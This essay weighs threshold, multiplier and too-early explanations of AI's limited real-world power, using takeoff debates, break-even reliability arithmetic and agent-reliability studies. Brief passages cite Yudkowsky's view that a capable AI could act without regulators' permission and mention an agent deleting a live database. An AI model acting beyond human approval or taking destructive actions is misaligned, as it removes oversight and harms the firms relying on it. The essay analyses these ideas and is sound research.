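# Evidence that would separate threshold, multiplier and too-early explanations of AI's limited power

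## What are the three explanations, and who holds them?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write faster than most people read and run day and night at a low hourly cost. Anyone with enough computers can start a thousand copies of one model in an afternoon, and can transfer what one copy has learned to the others exactly, as a file. Speed, easy copying, long running hours and exact sharing of knowledge are the *digital advantages* of software minds over people.

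A law firm whose partners had these advantages over every other firm would soon take over its market. AI systems have had them for years without gaining comparable power, meaning the ability to change things in the world, such as by earning money, running organisations, directing research or winning a conflict. Researchers disagree about why. If AI lacks some necessary ingredient, adding it could change a great deal in a short time. If the advantages already help, but only in proportion to AI's modest abilities, change should continue much as it has in the recent past. If AI already has the necessary abilities, most of the change would still be to come even if AI development stopped tomorrow.

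By late 2026, AI had advanced unevenly, and furthest in software. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, discussed coding agents, which are models that write, run and correct programs on their own, in a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said they were taking over the writing and debugging of code, perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest of the job, he said, was not shrinking, including finding out what customers need and answering for the finished product. AI had done worse at open-ended research. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reported in November that expert reviewers had flatly rejected the papers leading agents produced when asked to do their own AI research. It also cited bans on legal advice from AI and public resistance to self-driving cars that are already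 safer than human drivers as cases where ability was hardly the issue.

All three explanations depend on *competence*, which is how well one copy of a model does a given kind of work, not counting its speed, its price or the number of copies. Suppose a company wants a thousand sets of accounts done and can run a thousand copies of a model to do them.

According to the *threshold explanation*, digital advantages yield little until competence passes some level, and a great deal after that. Suppose a thousand copies of a model each prepare a set of accounts, and each has a one-in-ten chance of making an error that nobody would notice at a glance. Someone must then check all thousand sets, which may cost as much as doing the accounts by hand. If the model improves until nobody needs to check, the same thousand copies replace an accounting department, with no change in their speed or number. The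 *break-even reliability* is the success rate at which the good work just pays for the failures, the checking and the computing.

Under the *multiplier explanation*, AI has had limited power because its competence has been limited. Digital advantages multiply existing competence at every level, so power grows in step with competence, with no turning point. A thousand copies of a mediocre bookkeeper do a thousand times as much mediocre bookkeeping, which has some value, and a somewhat better model makes all of that work somewhat more valuable.

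Someone who holds the *too-early explanation* thinks that the model could do the accounts now, but the company's software does not connect to it, the auditors have no rules for accepting its work, and the managers have not decided what the remaining staff should do. On this view, today's models are already good enough to have large effects, but those effects depend on adoption, reorganisation and time. "Too early" here means too early for the effects to show. Someone who thinks that the models are not yet good enough holds the threshold explanation instead.

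Eliezer Yudkowsky comes closest to the threshold explanation, Paul Christiano to the multiplier, and Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor to the too-early explanation. None of them fits perfectly. They were mostly arguing about *takeoff*, the question of how fast the world will change as AI approaches and passes human ability, and they seldom separated speed and copying from competence as sharply as the definitions do.

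### The argument from chimpanzees

The best-known argument for a threshold comes from biology. Humans and chimpanzees split from a common ancestor about seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards, and the human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Humans are far more powerful than those differences would suggest. They have reactors, armies and spacecraft, and chimpanzees' survival depends on humans leaving them room to live.

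Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about superintelligent AI since the 2000s, takes this as a fact about intelligence in general. The blogger Scott Alexander laid out the reasoning in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano in late 2021. The number of neurons grew about fourfold from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and about fourfold again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase made little difference to the rest of the planet, while the second led to mathematics and nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky's explanation is that natural selection favoured brains that were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and these brains turned out to be general enough to learn chemistry, metallurgy and everything else that a nuclear plant requires, with no further biological change. An animal with only some of those abilities would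 not build even part of a nuclear plant.

A threshold of this kind can appear even when competence grows smoothly. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The climb from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the climb from 66 to 200 changes society completely. A historian who later found the right scale would still draw a smooth curve through both years.

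According to the threshold explanation, digital advantages start to matter once a mind is good enough to use them. Yudkowsky's illustration is a mind that runs a million times as fast as a human one. It would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and get through the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in 20.9 hours. He expects better thinking to matter more than faster thinking, but speed is easier to picture. A chimpanzee's mind at the same speed would presumably produce a vast amount of chimpanzee thought but no physics.

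Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already answered the argument three years earlier. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of very powerful AI first, and that version will already transform the economy. He made the testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, so even this prediction implies much faster growth, and Christiano still gave the fast alternative a chance of about one in three. The economist Robin Hanson had argued since 2008 for a slower course, more like the Industrial Revolution.

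Chimpanzees look like a counterexample to Christiano's view, since they seem only slightly less capable than humans but have had almost none of the impact. He replies that natural selection put little pressure on chimpanzees' abilities in technology, science or passing on knowledge, because being better at them gained an individual few extra offspring. Fairly simple changes might therefore have improved those abilities a great deal, and they improved quickly once circumstances changed and selection began to favor them. On this account, evolution smoothly improves the traits it currently selects for, while other traits can change abruptly. AI developers are in a different position because they sell usefulness. "When humans build AI, they will be optimizing for usefulness," Christiano wrote, and so he expected usefulness to rise fairly steadily, with very useful AI arriving well before AI that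 matches people across the board.

Alexander compares the chimpanzee lineage to a company that makes ever better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales leap from nearly nothing to millions. A company that cared about profit from the start would never have made such a leap. Yudkowsky granted that if people select for generality, the curve should look at least somewhat different from the one evolution followed, but he did not grant that it would be smooth. He argued that evolution found a small change that opened up many kinds of work at once, so such changes exist and AI developers could find one too. Alexander concluded that the analogy deserved little weight either way.

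### Did evolution overlook something simple?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, AI researcher Richard Ngo examined two further assumptions that he thought Christiano's reply needed: that chimpanzees lack culture because evolution did not select for it, and that AI developers will not overlook something similar.

Ngo weighed three possible reasons why other animals have so little culture, and gave what he called very rough probabilities for each being the most important. He gave 45% to the possibility that selection did not directly favour cultural skills, which would support Christiano's view. Language is useless to the first speaker if nobody listens, and a teacher gains little from giving an honest lesson. He gave 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for an animal without other human-level abilities. He gave the remaining 40% to the possibility that culture is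 of little use until an animal is already clever and sociable, which would support Yudkowsky's view.

This last possibility has some simple mathematics behind it. Let *p* be the probability that a learner copies a skill correctly from a teacher. If every learner in turn becomes a teacher, the chain runs for an average of 1/(1 − *p*) steps up to and including the first failure. That average is 2 steps at *p* = 0.5, 2.5 at 0.6, 10 at 0.9, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. Ngo used the doubling between 90% and 95% to suggest that a modest improvement in memory or attention could abruptly increase the value of culture, because skills that survive for many generations can serve as the basis for further skills. The mechanism is a good one, but it supports something a little weaker than a threshold, because the curve steepens without a sudden jump. Skills also differ in how hard they are to copy, so a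 species that slowly became more accurate would keep the easy ones first and add the rest over time, making the rise more gradual.

Ngo was more doubtful about the developers, giving only a 30% chance that they would continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement to their AI systems. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized neural networks in their book *Perceptrons*, the field dismissed for years the technique behind all of today's language models. Developers also understand the inside of their products less well than other engineers do, because an automatic training procedure sets the details. They may reward what they can easily measure and hope that the other abilities follow, which would repeat evolution's pattern with a different target. A late insight may also arrive when far more computing power is available, which would make the jump larger.

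The best reply to Ngo's argument is in his own footnotes. An animal has to be good at everything its survival requires, whereas people can supply the abilities an AI system lacks. A model that drafts contracts well but judges clients badly is still worth money to a lawyer who judges clients well. Because of this difference between AI and apes, the multiplier explanation can apply at levels of competence where an unaided system would achieve nothing. Ngo shifted only slightly towards very fast takeoff, and he noted that Christiano's scenario is already much faster than any mainstream view.

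Another version of the evolutionary argument compares AI training with evolution as a whole. Evolution slowly built brains that learn far faster than evolution does, so training might build something inside a model that gains abilities faster than training can add them. The result would be a sudden leap in AI abilities, called a "sharp left turn". Pope rejects this inference too in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

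In his 2020 essay *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding disputes Yudkowsky and Christiano's shared assumption that the difference between chimpanzees and humans lies mainly in their brains. He argues that individual humans are less impressive than the comparison suggests, and that chimpanzees even have better working memory. Humans have symbolic language and technology that each generation builds on, which chimpanzees lack entirely. Vinding describes acquiring these as steps from zero to one. A species that already has physics can make it more accurate, but it can't repeat the step from no physics to some. If he is right, AI cannot have the kind of advantage over humans that humans have over chimpanzees, because humans have already taken those steps.

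Vinding also disputes the idea that human abilities span a narrow range that AI would cross almost at once. In chess, more than four decades passed between the first program that could beat a novice and the one that beat the world champion in 1997. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, a beginner scores about 300, the best human ever reached 2882, and a perfect player would score an estimated 3600. The human range is therefore much wider than the gap between the best human and perfect play. Chess is only one game, as Vinding admits, but a wide range leaves room for partly useful systems, and the multiplier explanation depends on there being such room.

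Vinding's case is weakest where it moves from claims about understanding to claims about power. Two societies can both have language and cumulative technology and still differ enormously in what they can do to each other. Physics can begin only once, but that doesn't limit how much more a faster or better physicist could do with it.

His chronology matters more for the puzzle about AI. The leap in human power came long after the human brain appeared, over thousands of years in which people accumulated words, tools and institutions. Early humans could presumably have learned algebra if someone had taught them. So for most of the history of the species, people had the competence without the power, which is the too-early explanation applied to humans. The story can therefore support the view that competent minds may have to wait a long time before their surroundings make them powerful, even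 though it is usually cited as the great example of a threshold.

### Impact through applications and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar view from economic history in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet, not minor. They distinguish four stages: *invention*, the development of new methods such as language models; *innovation*, the development of products that use them; *adoption*, the decision to use a product; and *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through firms and institutions, including the changes in work that it requires. Each stage has its own speed limit, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades, as it did for earlier general-purpose technologies. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan said that the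 slowest part, the reorganisation of work around AI, had not really begun even in software.

Their follow-up essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, argues against the threshold explanation. Kapoor and Narayanan deny that reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, would have any sudden effect. They separate capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on where people let the system act. An AI could know more medicine than any doctor and still be unable to replace a medical researcher, since society will not allow it to run large experiments on patients. Their argument does not depend on progress slowing down. Some readers warmed to their view after a disappointing model release, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* told those readers they had misunderstood it, because impact would be gradual even if capabilities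 kept advancing rapidly.

Yet they do not think that today's models are already good enough and only lack customers. In measurements Narayanan presented in his talk, covering models released over about two years, accuracy rose steeply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time may always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. If it instead fails unpredictably on any task, the company can give it almost nothing without supervision. Both agents would get the same score on standard tests. Reliability is part of how well one copy does its work, so this objection is about competence and belongs with the threshold explanation.

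An important question is whether slow adoption is itself a result of AI's limited competence. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in the magazine Asterisk, Narayanan argued that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases on real tasks inside real organisations, and that this sets the pace. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra asked whether a more capable system might need less of that practice because it could carry over what it had learned in fields where data is plentiful. If so, a better model would remove some of what looks like institutional delay. Yudkowsky goes much further, arguing that regulators can hold up self-driving cars for years but cannot hold up an AI that is able to act without their approval. Kapoor and colleagues call the belief that superintelligence will overcome such obstacles "technological determinism", and accuse those who hold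 it of ignoring the obstacles.

### Combining the explanations

The three explanations can be combined. Although Kapoor and Narayanan oppose the idea of a general threshold, they accept that useful automation may arrive at very different times in different jobs. They also describe capability thresholds in particular fields as necessary, though not always sufficient, for transformative effects. In a combined account, each kind of work has its own threshold, a multiplier applies above it, and the results take time to show. For example, until a model can translate contracts reliably, running more copies mostly creates more checking. Once it can, twice as many copies translate about twice as many contracts, until something other than translation runs short. Law firms may still take years to change how they work. A contract translator would see a sudden change, but an economist adding up thousands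 of occupations, each with its own threshold and delay, could see a smooth curve and reasonably call it a multiplier.

If writing and debugging code makes up a third of the work of producing software and becomes instantaneous, the whole job takes two thirds as long, a speedup of 1.5 times. Running more copies of the model can't improve on that while the rest of the work stays the same. It may stay the same for several reasons. Models may not yet be good enough to find out what a customer wants, and companies may also not yet have arranged for anyone but an employee to be accountable for the product.

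Yudkowsky also combines the explanations. He expects regulation and institutional inertia to absorb most of what imperfect AI could do, so that economic growth looks ordinary until a system arrives that can act without permission. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about how the thresholds are spaced. If one general ability underlies most kinds of work, as he thinks it did for humans, a model that acquires it will pass most of the thresholds at nearly the same time, and it will already be able to work fast and run as many copies. If each kind of work needs its own data, products and practice, AI will pass the thresholds one by one over many years.

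## What would each explanation lead us to observe?

A small formula shows where the three explanations disagree. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its terms.

*Impact = copies × speed × net value of one copy's work × share of suitable work where firms deploy AI*

Copies (how many run at once) and speed (how many tasks each copy finishes in a day) represent the digital advantages. Net value is what an average task brings in after the user has paid for failures, checking and computing, so it depends mostly on competence. The last term measures diffusion.

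Suppose a thousand copies could each do fifty tasks a day at a net value of $2 a task, and firms have deployed AI on 5% of the work. The impact is $5,000 a day. It would also be $5,000 a day if the net value were ten cents a task and firms had deployed AI on all of the work. Most of the possible value depends on firms changing what they do in the first case, and on a better model in the second. We therefore can't tell from a low total which explanation is right.

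Under the threshold explanation, impact is low because net value is zero or negative for most kinds of work until competence passes some level. Under the multiplier explanation, net value is also small, but it is positive and rises with every improvement. Under the too-early explanation, net value is already high, and impact is low because the share of work is small.

### Break-even reliability

Suppose a task earns $10 if the model does it right and costs $30 if the model does it wrong, because someone has to refund the customer and redo the work. If the model succeeds with probability *q*, the average net value in dollars is 10*q* − 30(1 − *q*), or 40*q* − 30. That is zero when *q* is 0.75, so the break-even reliability is 75%.

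At a success rate of 70%, a thousand copies doing one task each lose $2,000, and two thousand copies lose $4,000. No firm that had calculated this would deploy the model, so an outside observer would see no impact and might conclude that the model was far from useful. At 80% the thousand copies gain $2,000, and at 90% they gain $6,000. Smooth progress in competence can thus produce a threshold in use. Even if the success rate rose by ten points every year, the observer would see no change when it went from 60% to 70%, because deploying the model would still lose money.

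The gain doesn't jump, and at 76% the thousand copies earn only $400. A firm might still give the model all of its tasks at that point, so the model can go from doing none of the work to doing all of it while the profit is still tiny. Profit then rises steeply because copying is cheap, and a firm that earns 40 cents a task can run a hundred thousand copies as soon as it has the work for them.

The break-even success rate differs from one kind of work to another. If success earns *G* and failure costs *L*, it is *L*/(*G* + *L*). Someone who asks for advertising slogans and throws away the bad ones might gain $10 from each success and lose $1 of time on each failure, which puts the break-even rate at about 9%. If a failure costs $990 instead, the rate is 99%. Early agents that wrote research reports proved more useful than agents that shopped on the web. In his conversation with Cotra in Asterisk,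 Narayanan attributed this to the shopping agents' taking actions that were expensive to get wrong.

Driving has one of the highest break-even levels. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee recalled that ten years earlier Waymo's self-driving software already handled 99% of cases correctly, and that the time it would take to reach 99.99% had turned out to be very hard to predict. A 99% success rate would be excellent for writing slogans, but it was far too low to remove the driver from the car.

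*Agentic Data Environments* (2026) contrasts the benefits of automation, which build up slowly over many successes, with costs that arrive all at once, as when an agent deletes a company's live database. If that costs $100,000 and each success earns $10, the agent must succeed 99.99% of the time to break even. The people who decide on automation therefore look at the worst case, and a better average doesn't persuade them while a catastrophe remains plausible. Their refusal may look like institutional slowness from outside, even when automation would lose money on average.

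An agent with a 70% success rate may be predictable, always succeeding on the same tasks, or random, with the same 70% chance on every task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues distinguish the two by running every task several times in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the study behind the measurements in Narayanan's talk. If an agent completes a task in a fraction *p* of the runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². The predictable agent scores 1 and the random one scores 0.16. In the $10 and $30 example, a firm that has learned which 700 of the thousand tasks the predictable agent can do earns $7,000 by giving it only those. The random agent loses $2,000 on the thousand. Across the 15 models the researchers tested, reliability lagged behind accuracy, so net value may well have risen less than accuracy scores suggest.

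### What a verifier changes

Now suppose the firm has a verifier, a cheap and trustworthy check such as a test suite for a program, that catches every failure, so each failure costs $2 instead of $30. Net value becomes 12*q* − 2, and break-even reliability falls from 75% to about 17%.

| Success rate | Result of 1,000 tasks without a verifier | Result of 1,000 tasks with a verifier |
|---|---|---|
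| 10% | −$26,000 | −$800 |
| 20% | −$22,000 | +$400 |
| 70% | −$2,000 | +$6,400 |
| 80% | +$2,000 | +$7,600 |
| 90% | +$6,000 | +$8,800 |

A model with a 70% success rate and a verifier earns more than a model with a 90% success rate and no verifier.

A verifier also lets speed and cheap copies make up for weak competence, because the agent can discard a rejected attempt and try again. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the expected cost of *n* steps in a row as *n*(1 + *c*)/(1 − *ε*), where each attempt at a step fails with probability *ε* and a perfect check costs *c* times as much as an attempt. A model that fails 30% of the time therefore costs 1.43 times as much as one that never fails, and a model that fails 90% of the time costs ten times as much. Even that may be affordable if an attempt costs a few cents. However, the formula assumes that attempts are independent. Retries help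 an agent that fails at random, but not one that always fails on the same tasks.

Real verifiers miss some failures. If one failure in ten goes undetected and costs the full $30, break-even reliability in the example rises from 17% to 32%. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) analyses a rule that gives the AI a limited number of attempts, releases the first answer to pass the check, and sends the task to a human expert if none passes. A more lenient check or a higher limit can let the AI handle more of the tasks, but the error rate among the released answers can rise or fall.

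*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a model in which firms automate a task when AI costs less than the human wage, but people can verify the result only if checking it costs less than they are willing to pay. AI might therefore write a legal opinion for less than a lawyer's wage, but checking the opinion could still be too expensive.

Volume also matters, because a large user can spread the fixed costs over more jobs. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) assumes a fixed cost of $100,000, a further $100 per job and staff time at $150 an hour. To save money, the AI must then save more than 67 hours per job over ten jobs, 34 over twenty or 14 over fifty, after subtracting the time people spend on checks and rework. A small firm and a large one could therefore both assess the same model correctly and reach opposite decisions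 about using it.

### Thresholds within one workflow

Most work consists of several steps, and this creates additional thresholds. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a firm that can have a worker do a step by hand, have AI do it and a worker check it, or have AI do several steps in a row with one check at the end. Chaining steps saves checking time, but the whole chain fails if any step fails.

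One of their examples has a hard step followed by an easy one. The hard step takes 6 units of time by hand and the easy step takes 8, while checking the AI's work on the easy step takes 4. AI quality is a number *α* between 0 and 1. The AI succeeds at the easy step with probability *α* and at the hard step with probability *α*¹¹. Below *α* = 0.5, the fastest plan uses no AI. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, the AI does only the easy step, and above that it does both, with a single check. The job takes 14 units of time until *α* reaches 0.5, about 10.3 at 0.92, and 4 when the AI is perfect, so more than half of the saving comes from raising *α* from 0.92 to 1.

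Quality rises smoothly throughout this example, and the thresholds arise only because the firm switches to a new plan. The order of the work matters too. In another of their examples, four steps alternate between easy and hard, and none is worth giving to AI. If the two easy steps are next to each other instead, the firm gives two of the four steps to AI. A firm that could rearrange its work this way would start to benefit from a model it had earlier been right to reject, as we would expect if the too-early explanation were right.

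### Three comparisons

Based on the formula, we can change one term at a time. *Adding copies* means running more copies of the same model, or running it faster, in the same setting. *Changing the model* means putting a better model into the same setting, with the same staff, tools and tasks. *Waiting* means keeping the same model and watching what happens as firms get used to it.

| | Threshold explanation | Multiplier explanation | Too-early explanation |
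|---|---|---|---|
| Adding copies or speed | Nothing useful from a weak model, a great deal from one that has passed the threshold | Gains from weak and strong models alike, in proportion to what one copy is worth | Large gains where a firm has already reorganised, small gains elsewhere |
| Changing the model | Most releases change little and one changes a great deal | Each release adds about as much as competence has risen | Little change, because the old model was good enough |
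| Waiting | Use stays low until a better model arrives | Use levels off once willing customers have the model | Impact keeps growing for years |
| Results that would count against it | Weak models that gain steadily from extra copies, or a long run of releases with steady gains | Extra copies of a weak model that add nothing, or a release whose effect far exceeds its rise in competence | A new model that transforms firms that changed nothing else, or an old one whose impact stalls after firms have reorganised |

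Adding copies of a model separates the threshold and multiplier explanations only if the model is weak, because both predict gains from adding copies of a strong one. If the too-early explanation is right, the setting matters more, and extra copies of even today's models should achieve a great deal in a firm that has already connected its systems and rewritten its rules.

Waiting is the most direct test of the too-early explanation, but it is also the hardest to carry out because customers usually move to a newer model long before they have reorganised around the old one. Older technologies offer a clearer example. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric power and left the rest of the building unchanged. The large gains came only after they rearranged the factory floor around power that could be delivered anywhere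 in the building, which took about forty years.

*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) comes close to a testable prediction about what changing the model would do. It cites a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software. Narayanan and Kapoor think that deciding what to build and answering for the result limit the gain in releases, and that even instant, perfect coding would change little. It would count heavily against their view if a later model led to many more releases from teams that had not reorganised. The same figures also fit the threshold explanation, if models haven't yet passed the thresholds for deciding what to build and delivering it. The size of the measured effect also depends on whether one counts lines of code or releases.

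### What blurs the comparisons

Competence itself can rise suddenly, so a sudden effect need not come from a threshold. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) looks for such leaps in more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of AI output on text-based tasks from across the US economy. It measures how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the rate falls steeply, a small improvement in the model takes tasks within a range of lengths from near-certain failure to near-certain success, which the paper calls a crashing wave. If it falls gently, the same improvement raises the success rate a little on all tasks, like a rising tide.

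They found that success rates fall gently as tasks get longer. Starting from a success rate of 60%, a task ten times as long has a predicted rate of about 53%. The predicted rate would be about 34% with the slope they calculated from data by the AI evaluation organisation METR, mostly on software and research tasks. They suspect that the kind of task explains most of the difference.

This is good evidence against sudden leaps in competence on written work, but it doesn't rule out thresholds in use. In the same study, frontier models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. That rise is enough to make AI profitable for work that breaks even at a 65% success rate, but not for work that breaks even at 75%. Mertens and colleagues gave the models all the information each task required, and they say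 they measured capability, not adoption.

Where competence follows a steep S-shaped curve over time, a chart of impact against time will show a jump under both the threshold and the multiplier explanations. A chart of impact against measured competence is more informative. It still needs careful reading under the multiplier explanation, because small gains in competence just above break-even produce very large proportional increases in impact. In the $10 and $30 example, going from 76% to 80% multiplies the profit by five.

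Falling prices can also be mistaken for gains in competence, because new models are often both better and cheaper. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a firm gives a task to AI when computing, retries and human review together cost no more than doing it by hand. Suppose the work takes an hour at $50 and review takes 12 minutes, or $10. The firm can then spend up to $40 on computing. At $2 per unit of computing, it will use AI for tasks that need up to 20 units, and at $1 for tasks that need up to 40. Halving the price brings in new work even though the model is no more competent. Lower prices would not make the 70% model in the earlier example worth using, because its losses come from its failures. To separate the effects of price and competence, it helps to ask whether the old model would have had the same effect at the new price.

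Better tools around an unchanged model are harder to classify. *READY or Not* (2026) defines reliability as a property of the agent together with its workflow and human oversight, so the same model has different reliabilities in different companies. When the firm in the example acquired a verifier, it went from losing $2,000 to gaining $6,400 with the same model. One could call this diffusion, because the model already had the ability and the firm lacked the right tools, or say that the model and its tools together passed a threshold. Researchers can avoid some of this disagreement by recording when the tools changed and when the model changed. They also need to keep the tools fixed when comparing two models.

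Adding up many kinds of work can hide thresholds. If a hundred kinds of work had break-even levels spread evenly between 50% and 100%, each percentage point of progress would make AI worthwhile in two more of them. The total would grow steadily, just as it would under the multiplier explanation. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, the share of tasks done by AI can also rise smoothly even though every task has a sharp cutoff. The total would jump if the break-even levels lay close together. Evidence about single occupations is therefore more useful here than evidence about whole economies.

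Even the use of AI is an imperfect sign of its value, because the person who hands work to AI may not bear the consequences of its mistakes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives an example in which an AI is right 65% of the time and a worker is right 75% of the time. Doing the work by hand takes effort, using the AI takes almost none, and the employer has more at stake than the worker does. The worker may well use AI on tasks where the employer would be better off without it.

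Competition can hide value in the opposite way. Cotra mentioned a proposal to track the share of real software problems on GitHub that AI solves instead of people. Once AI can solve a type of problem, people use it for every problem of that type, so the problems left open are ones it can't solve and progress is hard to see. Narayanan raised a similar difficulty about companies, asking how an AI that is good at running a company could have an advantage if every competitor has it too. A firm that adds a thousand copies before its rivals may earn a lot, but if every firm adds them, much of the benefit goes to customers through lower prices.

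### What would change Cotra's and Narayanan's minds?

Much of Cotra and Narayanan's conversation in Asterisk, published in April 2025, concerned what evidence would change their minds. Cotra asked whether Narayanan would change his view if a small team of engineers built an agent reliable enough to do someone's shopping or plan a wedding, but too slow and expensive to sell because it had to triple-check everything. He said it would be "super convincing", since he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He added that he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing alone could make agents reliable without new ideas.

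The experiment is useful because it removes most of the formula's factors. The agent has no speed, cheap copies or customers, so the result depends only on its competence. If it succeeds, cheaper computing will probably supply the other factors. If it can't plan weddings reliably on any budget, it lacks competence, and the too-early explanation fails for that kind of work. Triple-checking is also a way of adding copies, since it spends more computing on the same model. It would help only if the agent's checks caught mistakes that its first attempt had missed, and there is no test suite for wedding planning to help it find them.

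Cotra then suggested a more extreme case, a general personal assistant available in 2025 or 2026 that could send emails and book flights well enough for people to want it. Narayanan agreed that this would be a big shift. He counted about half a dozen barriers to such a product and said he would want to understand how they had all been overcome within a year or two. Such an assistant would show that impact can come quickly, but it would be weaker evidence about the cause, because a successful product combines a better model with better tools and a lower price. Narayanan would be most convinced if developers produced a real-world skill entirely or mostly in the laboratory, such as drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.

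Cotra also asked Narayanan to imagine having full access to AI companies' records of how they use their own systems. He said it would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views if the records showed AI doing the work of team leaders, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. AI companies are useful to examine because their staff know the tools well and want them to succeed. If AI remained marginal even there, slow adoption would be a poor explanation for its limited power. If the companies relied on it heavily while everyone else barely used it, diffusion would explain much of the difference.

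Cotra's position was closer to the threshold explanation. She suspected that one or two abilities, such as noticing one's own errors and learning from few examples, were holding back all the others. She thought that once AI reached human level at these, it might become reliable without years of practice in each field. In terms of the worked example, an agent that notices its own errors has a verifier for every kind of work, so break-even levels would all fall together and the total would jump. Narayanan thought reliability was more likely to improve slowly, but agreed that it didn't logically have to.

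Neither Narayanan nor Cotra had a good way to confirm that a model is learning something new rather than using what it already knows from training. Narayanan mentioned experiments that give a model a phrasebook for a language absent from its training data. Cotra found them unsatisfying because the model never had to become fluent, and Narayanan agreed that human-level fluency was the right standard.

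By July 2026 Narayanan was making the bolder claim, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, that AI's economic potential already exists and "is not gated by capability". He listed reliability among the barriers he expects to fall through decades of gradual adoption, not through laboratory work. This is hard to reconcile with what he told Cotra, because the slow, expensive and reliable agent that he would have found so convincing would be a gain in capability made in a laboratory.

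## Do more copies or more speed make the same model achieve more?

Giving each extra copy a separate job only multiplies the gain or loss from one copy. It is less obvious whether many copies of a weak model can together do a job that one copy usually fails. We would expect them to succeed under the multiplier explanation but not under the threshold explanation.

### Repeated attempts with a verifier

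If a model solves a problem with probability *p* and *k* copies each try it independently, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For a model with a 5% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 40% with 10 copies, 92% with 50 and more than 99% with 100. If a verifier can pick out the successful attempt, 50 copies of this model do as well on the problem as one copy of a model that solves it 92% of the time.

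*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated attempts with models that are now far out of date. The researchers gave an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a set of real bug reports from GitHub and checked its fixes with each project's own tests. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each, while the best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43%. Running more copies could also cost less than using another model. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for a total of $10.80, and one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

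By the formula, a model with a 15.9% chance of fixing each bug on every attempt would have fixed 97% of them in twenty attempts, far more than it did. But the 15.9% is an average over bugs the model fixes easily and bugs it almost never fixes, and repeated attempts help little with the second group. For several of the models that Brown and colleagues tested, the share of problems solved rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of attempts grew tenfold. Ten times the copies therefore solved more problems, but far fewer than ten times as many.

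More attempts also helped Gemma-2B, a small and very weak model from Google. It solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The eight Pythia models, which Brown and colleagues suspected had seen less code in training, solved none even with 10,000 attempts. The multiplier explanation can accommodate this result, since zero multiplied by 10,000 is still zero. But someone who had only used Pythia models would have good reason to conclude that there was a threshold.

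Another of their findings fits the multiplier explanation better. Within one family of models, the curves of problems solved against attempts had similar shapes, but the weaker models' curves were shifted towards more attempts. On tasks with a verifier, copies of a weaker model could therefore do as well as a stronger model if together they made a roughly fixed multiple of the stronger model's attempts.

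### Voting without a verifier

When nothing can check the answers, the copies can vote. Suppose 101 voters choose independently between two answers, and each is right 60% of the time. On average 61 of them vote for the right answer, and chance rarely moves that number by more than ten, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, which is much worse than asking a single voter. Adding voters helps above 50% accuracy and harms below it. When there are many possible answers, voting can help even if each voter is right less than half the time, because the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one.

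A model can be above this threshold on one question and below it on the next. As the number of votes grows, the team nearly always gives the answer that the model gives most often. Voting therefore raises accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on those it usually gets wrong, and the two effects may cancel across a whole test.

Brown and colleagues gave competition mathematics problems to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. They then tried to pick out the right answers by voting and by using another model to score them. Over the same range, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The model had produced a right answer to almost every problem, but these methods often failed to identify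 it.

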